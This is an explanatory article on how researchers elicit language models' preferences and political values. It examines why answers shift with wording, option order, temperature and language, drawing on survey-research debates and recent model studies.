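# Why Language Models' Stated Values Change with the Prompt: Noise, Absence or Context-Relative Preference

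## What is a standing desire, and how do researchers ask a language model what it prefers?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People can ask an assistant whether the rich pay too much tax, or whether it would rather write a poem or sort a list, and it will often answer. Some researchers collect these answers because an assistant with a political slant could shift opinion among its millions of users. Others want to know what a more independent AI system would aim at, if it aimed at anything, or whether AI systems have a welfare that depends on getting what they prefer. For all these purposes, it matters whether an answer expresses something that lasts beyond the conversation. Philosophers call a desire that lasts in this way a standing desire.

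### Standing and occurrent desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Ben, who wants a new pair of skates, to distinguish occurrent desires from standing ones. An occurrent desire is active now and plays some part in a person's thoughts, feelings or behaviour, as when Ben stops at a shop window to look at the price. He may want the skates at that moment and still spend the money on rent. He may also go on wanting them for two or three months before he buys any, though for most of that time he will be asleep or thinking about something else. A standing desire is one he has even when it plays no part in what he is thinking, feeling or doing.

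We credit Ben with a standing desire for skates because it would explain several things about him. He slows down at the shop window, reads an advertisement that other people skip, is pleased when his aunt asks for his shoe size, and would choose the skates over a concert ticket. If he lingered at the window but shrugged when his aunt asked for his size, his friends might wonder whether they had misheard him, whether he had ever wanted skates, or whether he wants them only in winter.

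The most widely held theory of desire makes this expectation part of the definition. To desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about, and a disposition covers many situations that never arise. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this idea to AI systems. They point out that, on several leading accounts, a system's desires depend on how it is disposed to act, which includes speaking, across a variety of possible circumstances. On these accounts, a model's answers are therefore evidence of what it desires, but one answer to one prompt shows very little.

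A standing desire can be real even if its effects vary. A parent who wants a child to do well may do less about it when sleepy or in low spirits, but few people would conclude that the parent wants it less. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real, and that a "standing desire" is just a disposition to produce them. The dispute matters little here, because on either view something has to persist between occasions and explain why they resemble each other.

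### How a chat model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a paragraph takes a hundred or more steps.

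*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training that set a model's weights. In pretraining, engineers run the network over text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. It will tend to continue a libertarian pamphlet in a libertarian vein and a socialist pamphlet in a socialist one, because the training text contains both. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on chosen examples of prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its outputs, so that it favours replies that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Any default manner and views the assistant has result from both stages.

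The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. Besides the user's question, it can include earlier turns of the conversation, instructions from the company that runs the assistant, and a list of permitted answers in a particular order. All of this can affect the probabilities of the model's possible answers. "What is your view on this?" and "What is your opinion on this?" mean the same thing to a person, but they are different inputs to the network and may produce different outputs.

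The last step is sampling, the picking of a token according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The network gives each token *i* a score *s*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose only the tokens "A" and "B" are in play and A's score is higher by one point. At temperature 1 the model answers A about 73 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent, and at temperature 2 it is 62 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero the model answers A every time.

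An answer can thus change for two quite separate reasons. If someone repeats an identical prompt, the draw may come out differently. If someone rewords the prompt, the probabilities themselves may shift before any draw takes place. Researchers handle the element of chance in different ways:

- Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, set the temperature to zero, so that any difference between two answers comes from the prompt.
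- Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, kept it at 1.0 and sent each prompt 100 times, which gives a spread of answers.
- In *Social Priors* (2026) the researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A and B as its first token, and so had no need to sample at all.

At temperature zero, a tiny change in a model's probabilities can completely reverse its answers. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards A answers A every time, and if a rewording shifts the lean to 49 to 51, it answers B every time. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. At temperatures above zero, this adds randomness, because an early word in the reasoning can affect the final choice.

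### What lasts between conversations

While the network processes a prompt, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Activations depend on the prompt and do not carry over into the next conversation, whereas the weights stay fixed after training and are the same for every user of a given version of the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use this difference to apply a philosophical distinction about belief to language models. They locate lasting, dispositional representations in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations.

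Desire fits the same scheme. An occurrent desire, if a model has any, would be a pattern of activations during a particular exchange. A standing desire would have to lie in the weights, because in a plain chat model nothing else survives from one conversation to the next. So when one version of a model gives opposite answers in two conversations, the difference must come from the prompt or from sampling, since the weights were the same. But not everything in the weights is a standing desire, because they also contain whatever enables the model to write both of those pamphlets, and a model can voice a view without holding it.

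Systems with a memory are an exception. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that wrap a language model in software that records goals, plans and observations in files as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, a group of these agents lived in a simulated town, and the written description of one agent included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went around town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do at the party. Its goal persisted as text that the software kept feeding back into the prompt. One could say that the agent had a standing desire and the underlying model did not, because a different file would have given the same model a different goal. Most experiments on what models prefer use no such file, so the place to look for a standing desire is the weights.

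### Four ways of asking

Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to get a model to state or show a preference, including the wording, the answer format and the sampling. The table below shows one question, about taxing the rich, in four common formats. The proposition in the first row comes from an existing questionnaire, and the other rows use the usual templates, adapted to it.

| Format | The tax question in that format | What the researcher records |
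|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree scale | "The rich are too highly taxed." Do you strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree? | The option the model picks |
| Forced choice between two outcomes | Which state of the world would you prefer? Option A: taxes on the rich go up. Option B: taxes on the rich go down. Answer only "A" or "B". | How often the model picks each letter |
| Open-ended answer | Write a post for your personal blog giving your opinion on whether the rich are too highly taxed. | The stance that a reader, or a second model, finds in the text |
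| Observed choice among tasks | Pick one task and complete it. Task A: draft a speech for raising taxes on the rich. Task B: draft a speech for cutting them. | Which task the model picks and carries out |

Agree/disagree scales come from surveys written for people. Röttger and colleagues examine one of these surveys, the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions on subjects from the economy to sex and religion. It offers the four answers in the table, with no neutral option, and converts the total into a position on two axes, economic left to right and social libertarian to authoritarian. Models may decline to pick an option, so researchers often add an instruction such as "Only answer with the label." The scale then also becomes a forced choice, meaning a question that makes the model pick one of the options.

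A forced choice asks a model to compare two outcomes instead of answering on a scale. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed models two at a time and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome instead of recording a single answer. With enough pairs, a researcher can try to rank all the outcomes from least to most preferred, which separate agree/disagree items don't allow. However, a model with no preference between a parrot and a property law must still choose one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore compared forced choice with an expanded version that also permits "Equal Preference"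 and "Depends".

Open-ended questions are closer to how people use chat assistants. Röttger and colleagues asked models to write a blog post or an opinion piece, or to speak on a podcast, about each of the 62 propositions, and then had GPT-4 sort the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". Two of the researchers checked the sorting by labelling 200 texts by hand. Tagliabue and Dung also left the subject open. In one prompt, they asked the model what it would most like to talk about or work on if it could choose anything. They then looked for themes that recurred across the replies.

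The first three formats collect stated preferences, which are what a model says it prefers when asked. Observed choices are meant to measure revealed preferences, which are what a model shows it prefers by what it does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered models two tasks and told them to name one on the first line, then do it. To save money, they cut off the output on long professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the prompt did not mention the limit, so the models were still choosing to take on the whole task. Tagliabue and Dung built a virtual environment with four rooms of letters for the model to read. One room held letters on topics the model had earlier named as its favourites, and the others held coding problems, repetitive chores and disparaging remarks. After a tour of all four rooms, the model could go where it liked, so the researchers could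 compare where it went with what it had said it preferred.

Researchers use "revealed" in different senses. In *Mind the Gap*, a model's revealed preferences are its picks in written moral dilemmas, where it carries nothing out. Wang and colleagues object to an earlier experiment of that type, in which a model read that it controlled a runaway trolley, because the case was hypothetical and the model faced no actual choice. Their own format has a different weakness, shown in the last row of the table. A model might pick the speech for cutting taxes because that speech is easier to write, in which case the choice would reveal nothing about its preferences on tax.

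Every format relies on assumptions like these. Tagliabue and Dung state explicitly that self-reports are informative only if the model has preferences it can introspect on, understands the question and is motivated to answer accurately. In their view, choices are informative only if they reflect preferences rather than a habit of pleasing people or a safeguard the developer put in.

Röttger and colleagues, among others, find that a model's answers flip when the wording or format of the question changes. But other researchers, including Mazeika and colleagues, find that models' choices form coherent rankings, in which a model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C.

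## What can it mean when an answer changes with the question?

Suppose a model answers in one conversation that the rich should pay more tax, and in another that they should pay less. There are at least three ways to read this. The noise reading is that the model has one stable preference about taxes, and at least one of the answers expresses it badly. The absence reading is that no preference lies behind either answer, and each prompt produced its answer on the spot. The context-relative reading is that the model has stable preferences whose content depends on the situation, so both answers may be accurate if the conversations differed in some relevant way. Political scientists developed versions of all three between 1964 and 1992, in a debate about why people change their answers to survey questions. Many of the tests that researchers can now run on models come from that debate.

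### Firm views and coin tosses

The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked them the same questions about policy. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in papers of 1964 and 1970 that only about 65% of people took the same side of a typical question in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

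Converse had good reason to doubt that people's answers changed because they had changed their minds. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the debate and puts the correlations between answers two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 means the earlier answers predict the later ones perfectly and 0 means they don't predict them at all. The correlations over four years were about as high. If people had been changing their minds at a steady rate, a correlation of 0.4 over two years should have dropped to about 0.16 over four.

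Converse proposed instead that the public consists mostly of two groups: people with firm views that do not change, and people with no view, or a "non-attitude", who pick an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer or hide their ignorance. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people in 100 hold a firm view and 80 toss a coin at each interview. About 40 of the coin-tossers will switch sides between the first interview and the second. The other 60 people will look consistent, but 40 of them will have repeated their answer by luck. Everyone who switched must be a coin-tosser, so their second answers should not predict their third. Most of the 60 should give the same answer again, but many will switch.

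Converse ran this test on the proposition that government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. He chose it because nobody was debating the subject in those years, so people with real opinions had no reason to change them (Kuklinski and Peyton, 2007, *Belief Systems and Political Decision Making*). His model predicted a correlation between the second and third interviews of 0 among the people who had switched and 0.47 among those who had not. He found 0.004 and 0.49. The model fit less well on other questions, and he allowed for a small third group who really had changed their minds.

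Other evidence also suggests that people answer questions on which they have no view. Smith describes a 1978 survey in which 4.7 per cent of people said they didn't know where they stood on a scale from liberal to conservative. When interviewers offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4 per cent chose it. In an older study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, between 14 and 47 per cent of the people who could not define a term used in a question still gave an opinion on it. Non-attitudes were more common on some subjects than others. Kuklinski and Peyton note that in a panel from 1972 to 1976, people's views on abortion, school busing and legalising marijuana were highly stable, while most of their other policy preferences were not.

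### Firm views and vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the interviews from the 1950s and estimated that vague questions and answer options accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers. A person with a settled opinion of foreign aid may still hesitate between "agree" and "agree strongly", or wonder on one occasion whether the question covers disaster relief.

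The statistics behind this argument treat each answer as a true position plus a random error. A question's reliability, *R*, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true positions. Three interviews are enough to separate error from real change. Let *r* stand for the correlation between the answers in two interviews and *s* for the correlation between the true positions. If the errors are independent and equally large each time, and change in one interval does not depend on earlier change, then

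$$r_{12}=R\,s_{12},\qquad r_{23}=R\,s_{23},\qquad r_{13}=R\,s_{12}\,s_{23}$$

and it follows that *R* equals $r_{12}r_{23}/r_{13}$. Take 0.40 for both two-year correlations and 0.38 for the four-year one, which are invented figures in Converse's range. *R* comes out at 0.42, and the true positions correlate at 0.90 over four years. The answers wobble a great deal while the views underneath hardly move. Using a method of this type on the real data, Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, put the four-year stability of people's attitudes at 0.84.

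Both theories explain why the correlations did not fall with time, since neither random answers nor measurement errors accumulate, so researchers looked at whose answers varied most. If answers vary because people lack opinions, those who follow politics closely should give more stable answers. But Achen found only slight differences between respondents, and Erikson's estimates of error were, if anything, a little higher for the politically sophisticated. This suggests that the fault lies in the questions, which were the same for everyone.

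Erikson also makes a point that matters for language models. The error theory defines a person's true position as the average of the answers they would give over many repetitions. An analyst can calculate that average even for someone who has no opinion and answers by tossing a coin. Every respondent therefore has a true position by definition, and "non-attitude" is strictly speaking a misnomer.

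### Whatever comes to mind

Converse and Achen disagreed about how many people have opinions, but both assumed that anyone with an opinion has a single, fixed one. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected that assumption. In their model, most people hold conflicting "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. A question brings some of these to mind, and the person answers by averaging them. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the person has thought about recently. If 80 per cent of someone's considerations are liberal and only one comes to mind each time, that person will give a liberal answer in about 80 per cent of interviews, so their answers vary around a lasting tendency.

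To test this, Zaller and Feldman used a survey that asked 457 people in May 1987, and 360 of them again in June, about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Interviewers also asked people what came to mind as they answered. One teacher wanted more public spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Among people whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly split between the sides, only 50 to 59 per cent gave the same answer twice, depending on the question, compared with 87 to 96 per cent of those whose remarks all favoured one side. However, the evenly split groups had no more than eleven people each, and the contrast was weaker in the half of the survey where people discussed the issue before answering. Contrary to one of the model's predictions, making people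 stop and think first did not make their answers more stable from one month to the next.

Their model also explains why answers move in a predictable direction, which pure error does not. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73 per cent among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

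Zaller and Feldman thought that most people have no true attitude at the level of detail that surveys ask about, rather than a firm preference for each context. But the case of the reporters comes close to the context-relative reading. The earlier question presumably made people think of fair exchange. Someone could, on reflection, have one stable preference with a condition attached, that Soviet reporters should be let in as long as American reporters can go there. The teacher's answers are harder to describe this way, because the survey did not change between May and June.

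Chance may matter more than any of these theories suggest. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent of people changed their answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone answered at random. Replacing four flawed questions with better-written versions made no significant difference. Better wording may not help, they explain, because a loaded word pushes a person the same way both times, which biases the answers without making them less consistent. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decision making.

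### What each reading predicts for a language model

Jenke and King had to argue that nothing relevant changed between the two questions and that people did not remember the first one. With a language model, a researcher can meet both conditions by starting a new conversation, and can also reduce randomness by lowering the temperature. The human percentages are not a benchmark for models, since the questions and the ways of repeating them differ, but the same tests can be used on models with some adjustment.

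Converse sorted people into those with a view and those without. A model is a single respondent, so one would sort questions instead, and the model may well have a settled preference on some subjects and none on others. The absence of a preference may also look different in a model. A person with no opinion answers at random, but a model with no preference may give the same answer every time it receives a particular prompt, because some trivial feature of the prompt, such as which option comes first, determines the answer.

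| Test | Noise reading | Absence reading | Context-relative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the options or reword the question | Answers flip mainly on close calls | Answers follow the position or wording, on any question | Answers flip mainly on close calls |
| Average over many rewordings, then repeat with a fresh set | The two averages agree | The two averages often disagree | The averages agree within each context |
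| Change something that bears on the question | One fixed ranking accounts for the result | No orderly pattern | Answers shift the same way each time |
| Allow "no preference" and "depends" | The model rarely picks either, except on close calls | The model often picks "no preference" | The model often picks "depends" until the prompt supplies the context |

Random error should change answers more often on close calls than on other questions, because an error that can reverse a 51 to 49 preference will seldom reverse a 95 to 5 one. Random utility models express this as a formula. The last row of the table is the least conclusive, since developers may have trained a model to sound neutral on politics, and it could then pick "no preference" whatever its preferences are.

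Converse also suggested a way to tell whether his random respondents had no opinion about electric power and housing or were so evenly torn that their answers came out 50–50. Making the proposition slightly more or less extreme should tip the torn respondents one way, while those with no opinion would go on answering at random. One could similarly ask a model whether it prefers the current top rate of tax or a rate of 30, 40, 50 and so on up to 90 per cent. If it has a preference about taxing the rich, its answers should change in an orderly way as the rate rises, whatever the wording. If the answers jump back and forth, and jump differently when the options change places, that supports the absence reading.

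### Splitting the variation into parts

These tests require a researcher to know how much of the variation comes from each source. Write *Y* = 1 if the model picks a given option and *Y* = 0 if it picks the other. Four things can vary: the item *i*, which is the subject of the question; the context *c*, meaning a change that bears on the answer; the surface form *s*, such as the order of the options; and the random draw when the researcher repeats an identical prompt. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of *Y* accordingly:

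$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)}_{\text{item}}+\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_{ic}\mid i)]}_{\text{context}}+\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_{ics}\mid i,c)]}_{\text{surface}}+\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid i,c,s)]}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Here *μ* is the average answer for the item, context or surface form in its subscript, and *E* is the average over the others. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the same method to test questions with right answers. Its parts are item difficulty, the effect of altering the prompt and variation between runs. Preferences need the extra part for context because a change of context may be a good reason to answer differently.

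Suppose a model advises a town, and a researcher asks it two questions, varying whether the town's budget is in deficit or surplus and whether a given option is listed first or second. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Town budget | Listed | Probability of picking it at temperature 1 | Picks it at temperature 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise tax on the rich | Deficit | First | 0.9 | Yes |
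| Raise tax on the rich | Deficit | Second | 0.7 | Yes |
| Raise tax on the rich | Surplus | First | 0.6 | Yes |
| Raise tax on the rich | Surplus | Second | 0.4 | No |
| Spend more on parks | Deficit | First | 0.3 | No |
| Spend more on parks | Deficit | Second | 0.1 | No |
| Spend more on parks | Surplus | First | 0.6 | Yes |
| Spend more on parks | Surplus | Second | 0.4 | No |

The overall average at temperature 1 is 0.5, which makes the total variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The tax item averages 0.65 and the parks item 0.35. Each is 0.15 from the overall average, so the item part is 0.15² = 0.0225, or 9 per cent of the total. Within each item, the deficit and surplus averages also lie 0.15 from the item's average, which gives another 9 per cent for context. Listing an option first or second moves its probability 0.1 up or down, which gives 0.01, or 4 per cent, for surface form. Sampling accounts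 for the other 78 per cent. Repeating the calculation on the last column gives a very different split:

| Source of variation | Share at temperature 1 | Share at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 9% | 25% |
| Context | 9% | 25% |
| Surface form | 4% | 50% |
| Sampling | 78% | 0% |

Both columns describe the same model. At temperature 1 its answers look erratic but barely sensitive to the order of the options, while at temperature 0 they look perfectly steady until someone swaps the options. The order effect is so strong at temperature 0 because the two options are almost equally likely in both surplus cases. A large surface share at temperature 0 therefore does not by itself show that the model has no preferences. The probabilities at temperature 1 are more informative because they show how close the two options were in each case.

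This is why the word "noise" needs care with models. In a human survey, researchers can estimate error by asking the same question again. A model at temperature 0 almost always gives the same answer (tiny rounding differences can occasionally change it), so it would get a near-perfect score on that test. If swapping the options then reverses the answer, the reversal isn't random either, since anyone who sends the second prompt will get it. Calling it noise means claiming that the researcher could equally well have used any prompt from a whole family, and that the prompts' effects would largely cancel out. Repeating one prompt does not cancel them. In the example, asking about the tax a thousand times with "raise" listed first still gives a probability 0.1 too high, whereas averaging the two orders removes the bias.

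That claim depends on which prompts belong to the family. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all the variants to measure the same thing, so it changes the wording but keeps the task, content, answer format and level of reasoning fixed. Swapping two options clearly meets this standard, but other changes are harder to classify. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates sampling variation from ten random seeds. It estimates prompt variation at temperature 0, using 30 versions of each question that combine three tones with ten persona wordings. If some of those wordings suggest a different sort of speaker, the estimate of prompt variation will include some effects of context as well as surface form. Because it is made at temperature 0, it will also exaggerate the effect of wording when two answers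 are almost equally likely, for the reason in the example.

Researchers can also treat the method of asking as a source of variation. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares several models' answers about the same outcomes across several instruments, or ways of eliciting a preference. It separates the variance in a model's preferences among outcomes that holds across instruments (*a*) from the variance that appears only when that model is paired with a particular instrument (*b*). Its main measure is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* were 0.03 and *b* 0.01, the ratio would be 0.25, and most of the measured preference would hold under a different instrument. A ratio near 1 would mean that the results describe a model paired with one way of asking, and that another way could well produce a different ranking.

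## How much do a model's stated values change with wording, format and language?

### Forced answers and the Political Compass

In early 2024 Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. In 10 of them, the prompts pressed the model to pick one of the test's four answers. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 propositions and the four options without telling them to choose. Two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 together picked an option in only one of 248 replies. Mistral 7B chose most often but still gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Two of the researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express opinions, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

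They then increased the pressure in steps, ending with a prompt in which the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die unless the model chose an answer. GPT-3.5 gave usable answers to at least 80 per cent of the propositions under every version of the prompt that forced a choice. GPT-4 hardly ever complied. Llama 2 followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned the lost job. A forced test therefore covers only the models that comply, and a different kind of pressure would select different models.

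The next experiment kept two models that had answered nearly everything, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and changed only the question before each proposition, using ten versions that asked for the model's opinion, view, perspective and so on. Both models stayed on the libertarian left throughout, but the wording moved their scores further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". At least one change of wording reversed GPT-3.5's answer on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's on 14.

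Finally, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. In these texts, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. Random error would have produced some changes in each direction, so the format itself must have shifted the answers. The models may tend to agree when they answer multiple-choice questions, or to argue against a proposition when they write about it. Of the 200 hand-labelled texts, 79 per cent expressed disagreement with the proposition.

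Röttger and colleagues ran all these tests at temperature zero, which can exaggerate the effect of wording. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the same test to eight open models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels and other features. They recorded the probability of each answer, which let them calculate how the results would vary at any temperature. For the larger models, the total variation stayed roughly the same across temperatures, but more of it came from chance at high temperatures and more from the prompt at low ones. Some of the reversals that Röttger and colleagues found on the Political Compass would therefore have appeared as mixed answers to a single prompt if they had used a higher temperature and asked repeatedly.

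### Answer order, scales and roles

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five larger and later models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four possible answers. In one comparison they reversed the order of the answers, so that "not at all important" came first instead of "very important". They also compared replies that gave an answer's number with replies that gave its full text.

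To measure how large the changes were, all answers were put on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared with the replies of people in 15 countries. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Every model's answers shifted significantly, often by more than that, which makes it hard to claim from one questionnaire that a model's values are closer to those of Germany than of Japan. A model could shift by 0.114 without a wholesale change of view. One step on a four-point scale is worth 0.33, so moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions would be enough.

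In Khan and colleagues' hiring test, the five models rated cover letters instead of answering questions about values. GPT-4o had rewritten real cover letters for technology jobs into pairs with the same content but contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs for each of six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. The researchers varied how they asked the models to rate the letters.

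| What changed | Versions | Dimensions with a clear shift (p < 0.01), out of six | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Rate at once, or explain first | 3 | 0.77 |
| Role | Hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 | 0.37 |
| Comparison | Compare two letters, or rate each separately | 3 | 0.17 |
| Scale | 4, 5 or 6 points | 4 | 0.09 |

The effects in the first and third rows are differences between two averages. The others are standard deviations of three averages, which tend to be smaller, so the table understates the effects of role and scale by comparison. Asking for reasons had its largest effect on whether a model preferred a long-term or a short-term outlook, and almost no effect (0.015) on preferences about hierarchy.

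Other researchers have found that option order matters most in small models. *QSTN* (2025) describes tests in which all nine models favoured whichever option came last. Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, chose one option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the option order moved the average answer of a model with 3.5 billion weights by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a political test, this bias can be mistaken for a political view. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model which always picked "strongly disagree" because it came first would land 4.4 points towards the authoritarian end of the compass, on a scale from −10 to 10.

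*AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, found more stable results. When it reversed the options, models' new scores correlated at 0.93 with their old ones, and the average hardly moved. But a score averaged over many questions can stay the same while individual answers flip in both directions. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how strongly they would support particular tweets, then reworded the question and reversed the five-point scale. After correction for the reversal, the two ratings of a tweet differed by 1.05 points on average, and by more than one point in 29 per cent of cases.

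### Evidence that models are fairly consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion than Röttger and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to help write some 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They compared each model's answers across rewordings of one question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the model gives the same probability to "support" every time, and about 0.46 if it switches completely from support to opposition. They also asked 165 people the English questions on controversial American topics.

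Models with at least 34 billion weights were as consistent as the people, or more so. Across related questions on a topic, Llama 3 scored 0.19 on average and the people 0.29, where a lower score means more consistent. However, the measure favours the models. It uses a model's probabilities, so a move from 55 to 45 per cent support barely changes its score, while a person who is equally torn and says yes once and no once counts as having switched completely. The measure also doesn't distinguish a firm view from no view, so a model that gave "support" a probability of 50 per cent on every question would get a perfect score.

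Consistency was weaker on controversial topics. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for inconsistency on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. The difference between controversial and uncontroversial topics may be partly due to the questions, because "yes" meant support in 94 per cent of those on uncontroversial American topics but 65 per cent of those on controversial ones. A model that tends to say yes would therefore look less consistent on controversial topics. But that tendency wouldn't affect consistency across rewordings of a single question, and Moore and colleagues found that models were less consistent on controversial topics even then. In *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Moore called the models "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics" and said that people shouldn't ascribe such values to them.

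Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. Their standard prompt told the model to pretend to be a voter and say whether it supported or opposed a policy. They repeated 92 questions with other verbs, such as "imagine", and once with no role. Among the 33 models that answered often enough, agreement with the original answers was about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a model that supports half the policies, this means that about one answer in seven changed. They describe the positions as "essentially invariant" to the verb, which may be fair for a model's overall position but less so for its individual answers.

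They also found that models mix liberal and conservative answers across topics. Mistral Large, for instance, took liberal positions on healthcare and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. Their figures imply that a typical model gave about 82 per cent of its answers on one political side, much like strongly partisan voters, whereas the median voter gave about 73 per cent. Mixing positions across topics differs from prompt sensitivity, because a person can hold liberal views on abortion and conservative views on policing for a lifetime.

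The effect of post-training on consistency seems to depend on how consistency is measured. Moore and colleagues measured whether a model gives similar answers to similar questions, and found that base models were mostly more consistent than the chat models built from them. Aldahoul and colleagues measured whether a model's answers all belong to the same political side, and found that base models were less consistent. Post-training could plausibly increase the second kind of consistency and reduce the first, by giving the model a recognisable political profile that it expresses more strongly in some wordings than in others.

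### The same question in several languages

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. They used the official version in each language and ran it four times at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how far each model's scores moved when the language changed from English to French. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards authoritarian answers. The last column shows how closely a model's English answers matched its answers to a reworded English test, where 1 is a perfect match.

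| Model | Economic shift, English to French | Social shift, English to French | Match between original and reworded English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.78 | +4.18 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | −0.94 | −2.41 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.72 | −0.83 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.31 | −0.63 | 0.95 |
| Mistral Large | −1.31 | −2.04 | 0.91 |

French did not shift the models in a consistent political direction in this test, since it moved GPT-3.5 to the right and GPT-5.2 to the left. All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French moved out of the libertarian half of the chart. The order of the models was less stable. Four or five of the ten pairs swapped places when the test was in Spanish or French, although some of these pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

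Translation could explain such shifts if it changed the meaning of the questions. Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 propositions and flagged ten whose meaning had changed. These ten, about 16 per cent of the test, accounted for 17 per cent of the Spanish–English differences on the economic axis and 22 per cent on the social axis. Removing them did not reverse any of the clear shifts. The researchers then used a translation program to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. The new Spanish wording differed from the official version in 55 of the 62 propositions, yet 12 of the 13 clear shifts between languages remained.

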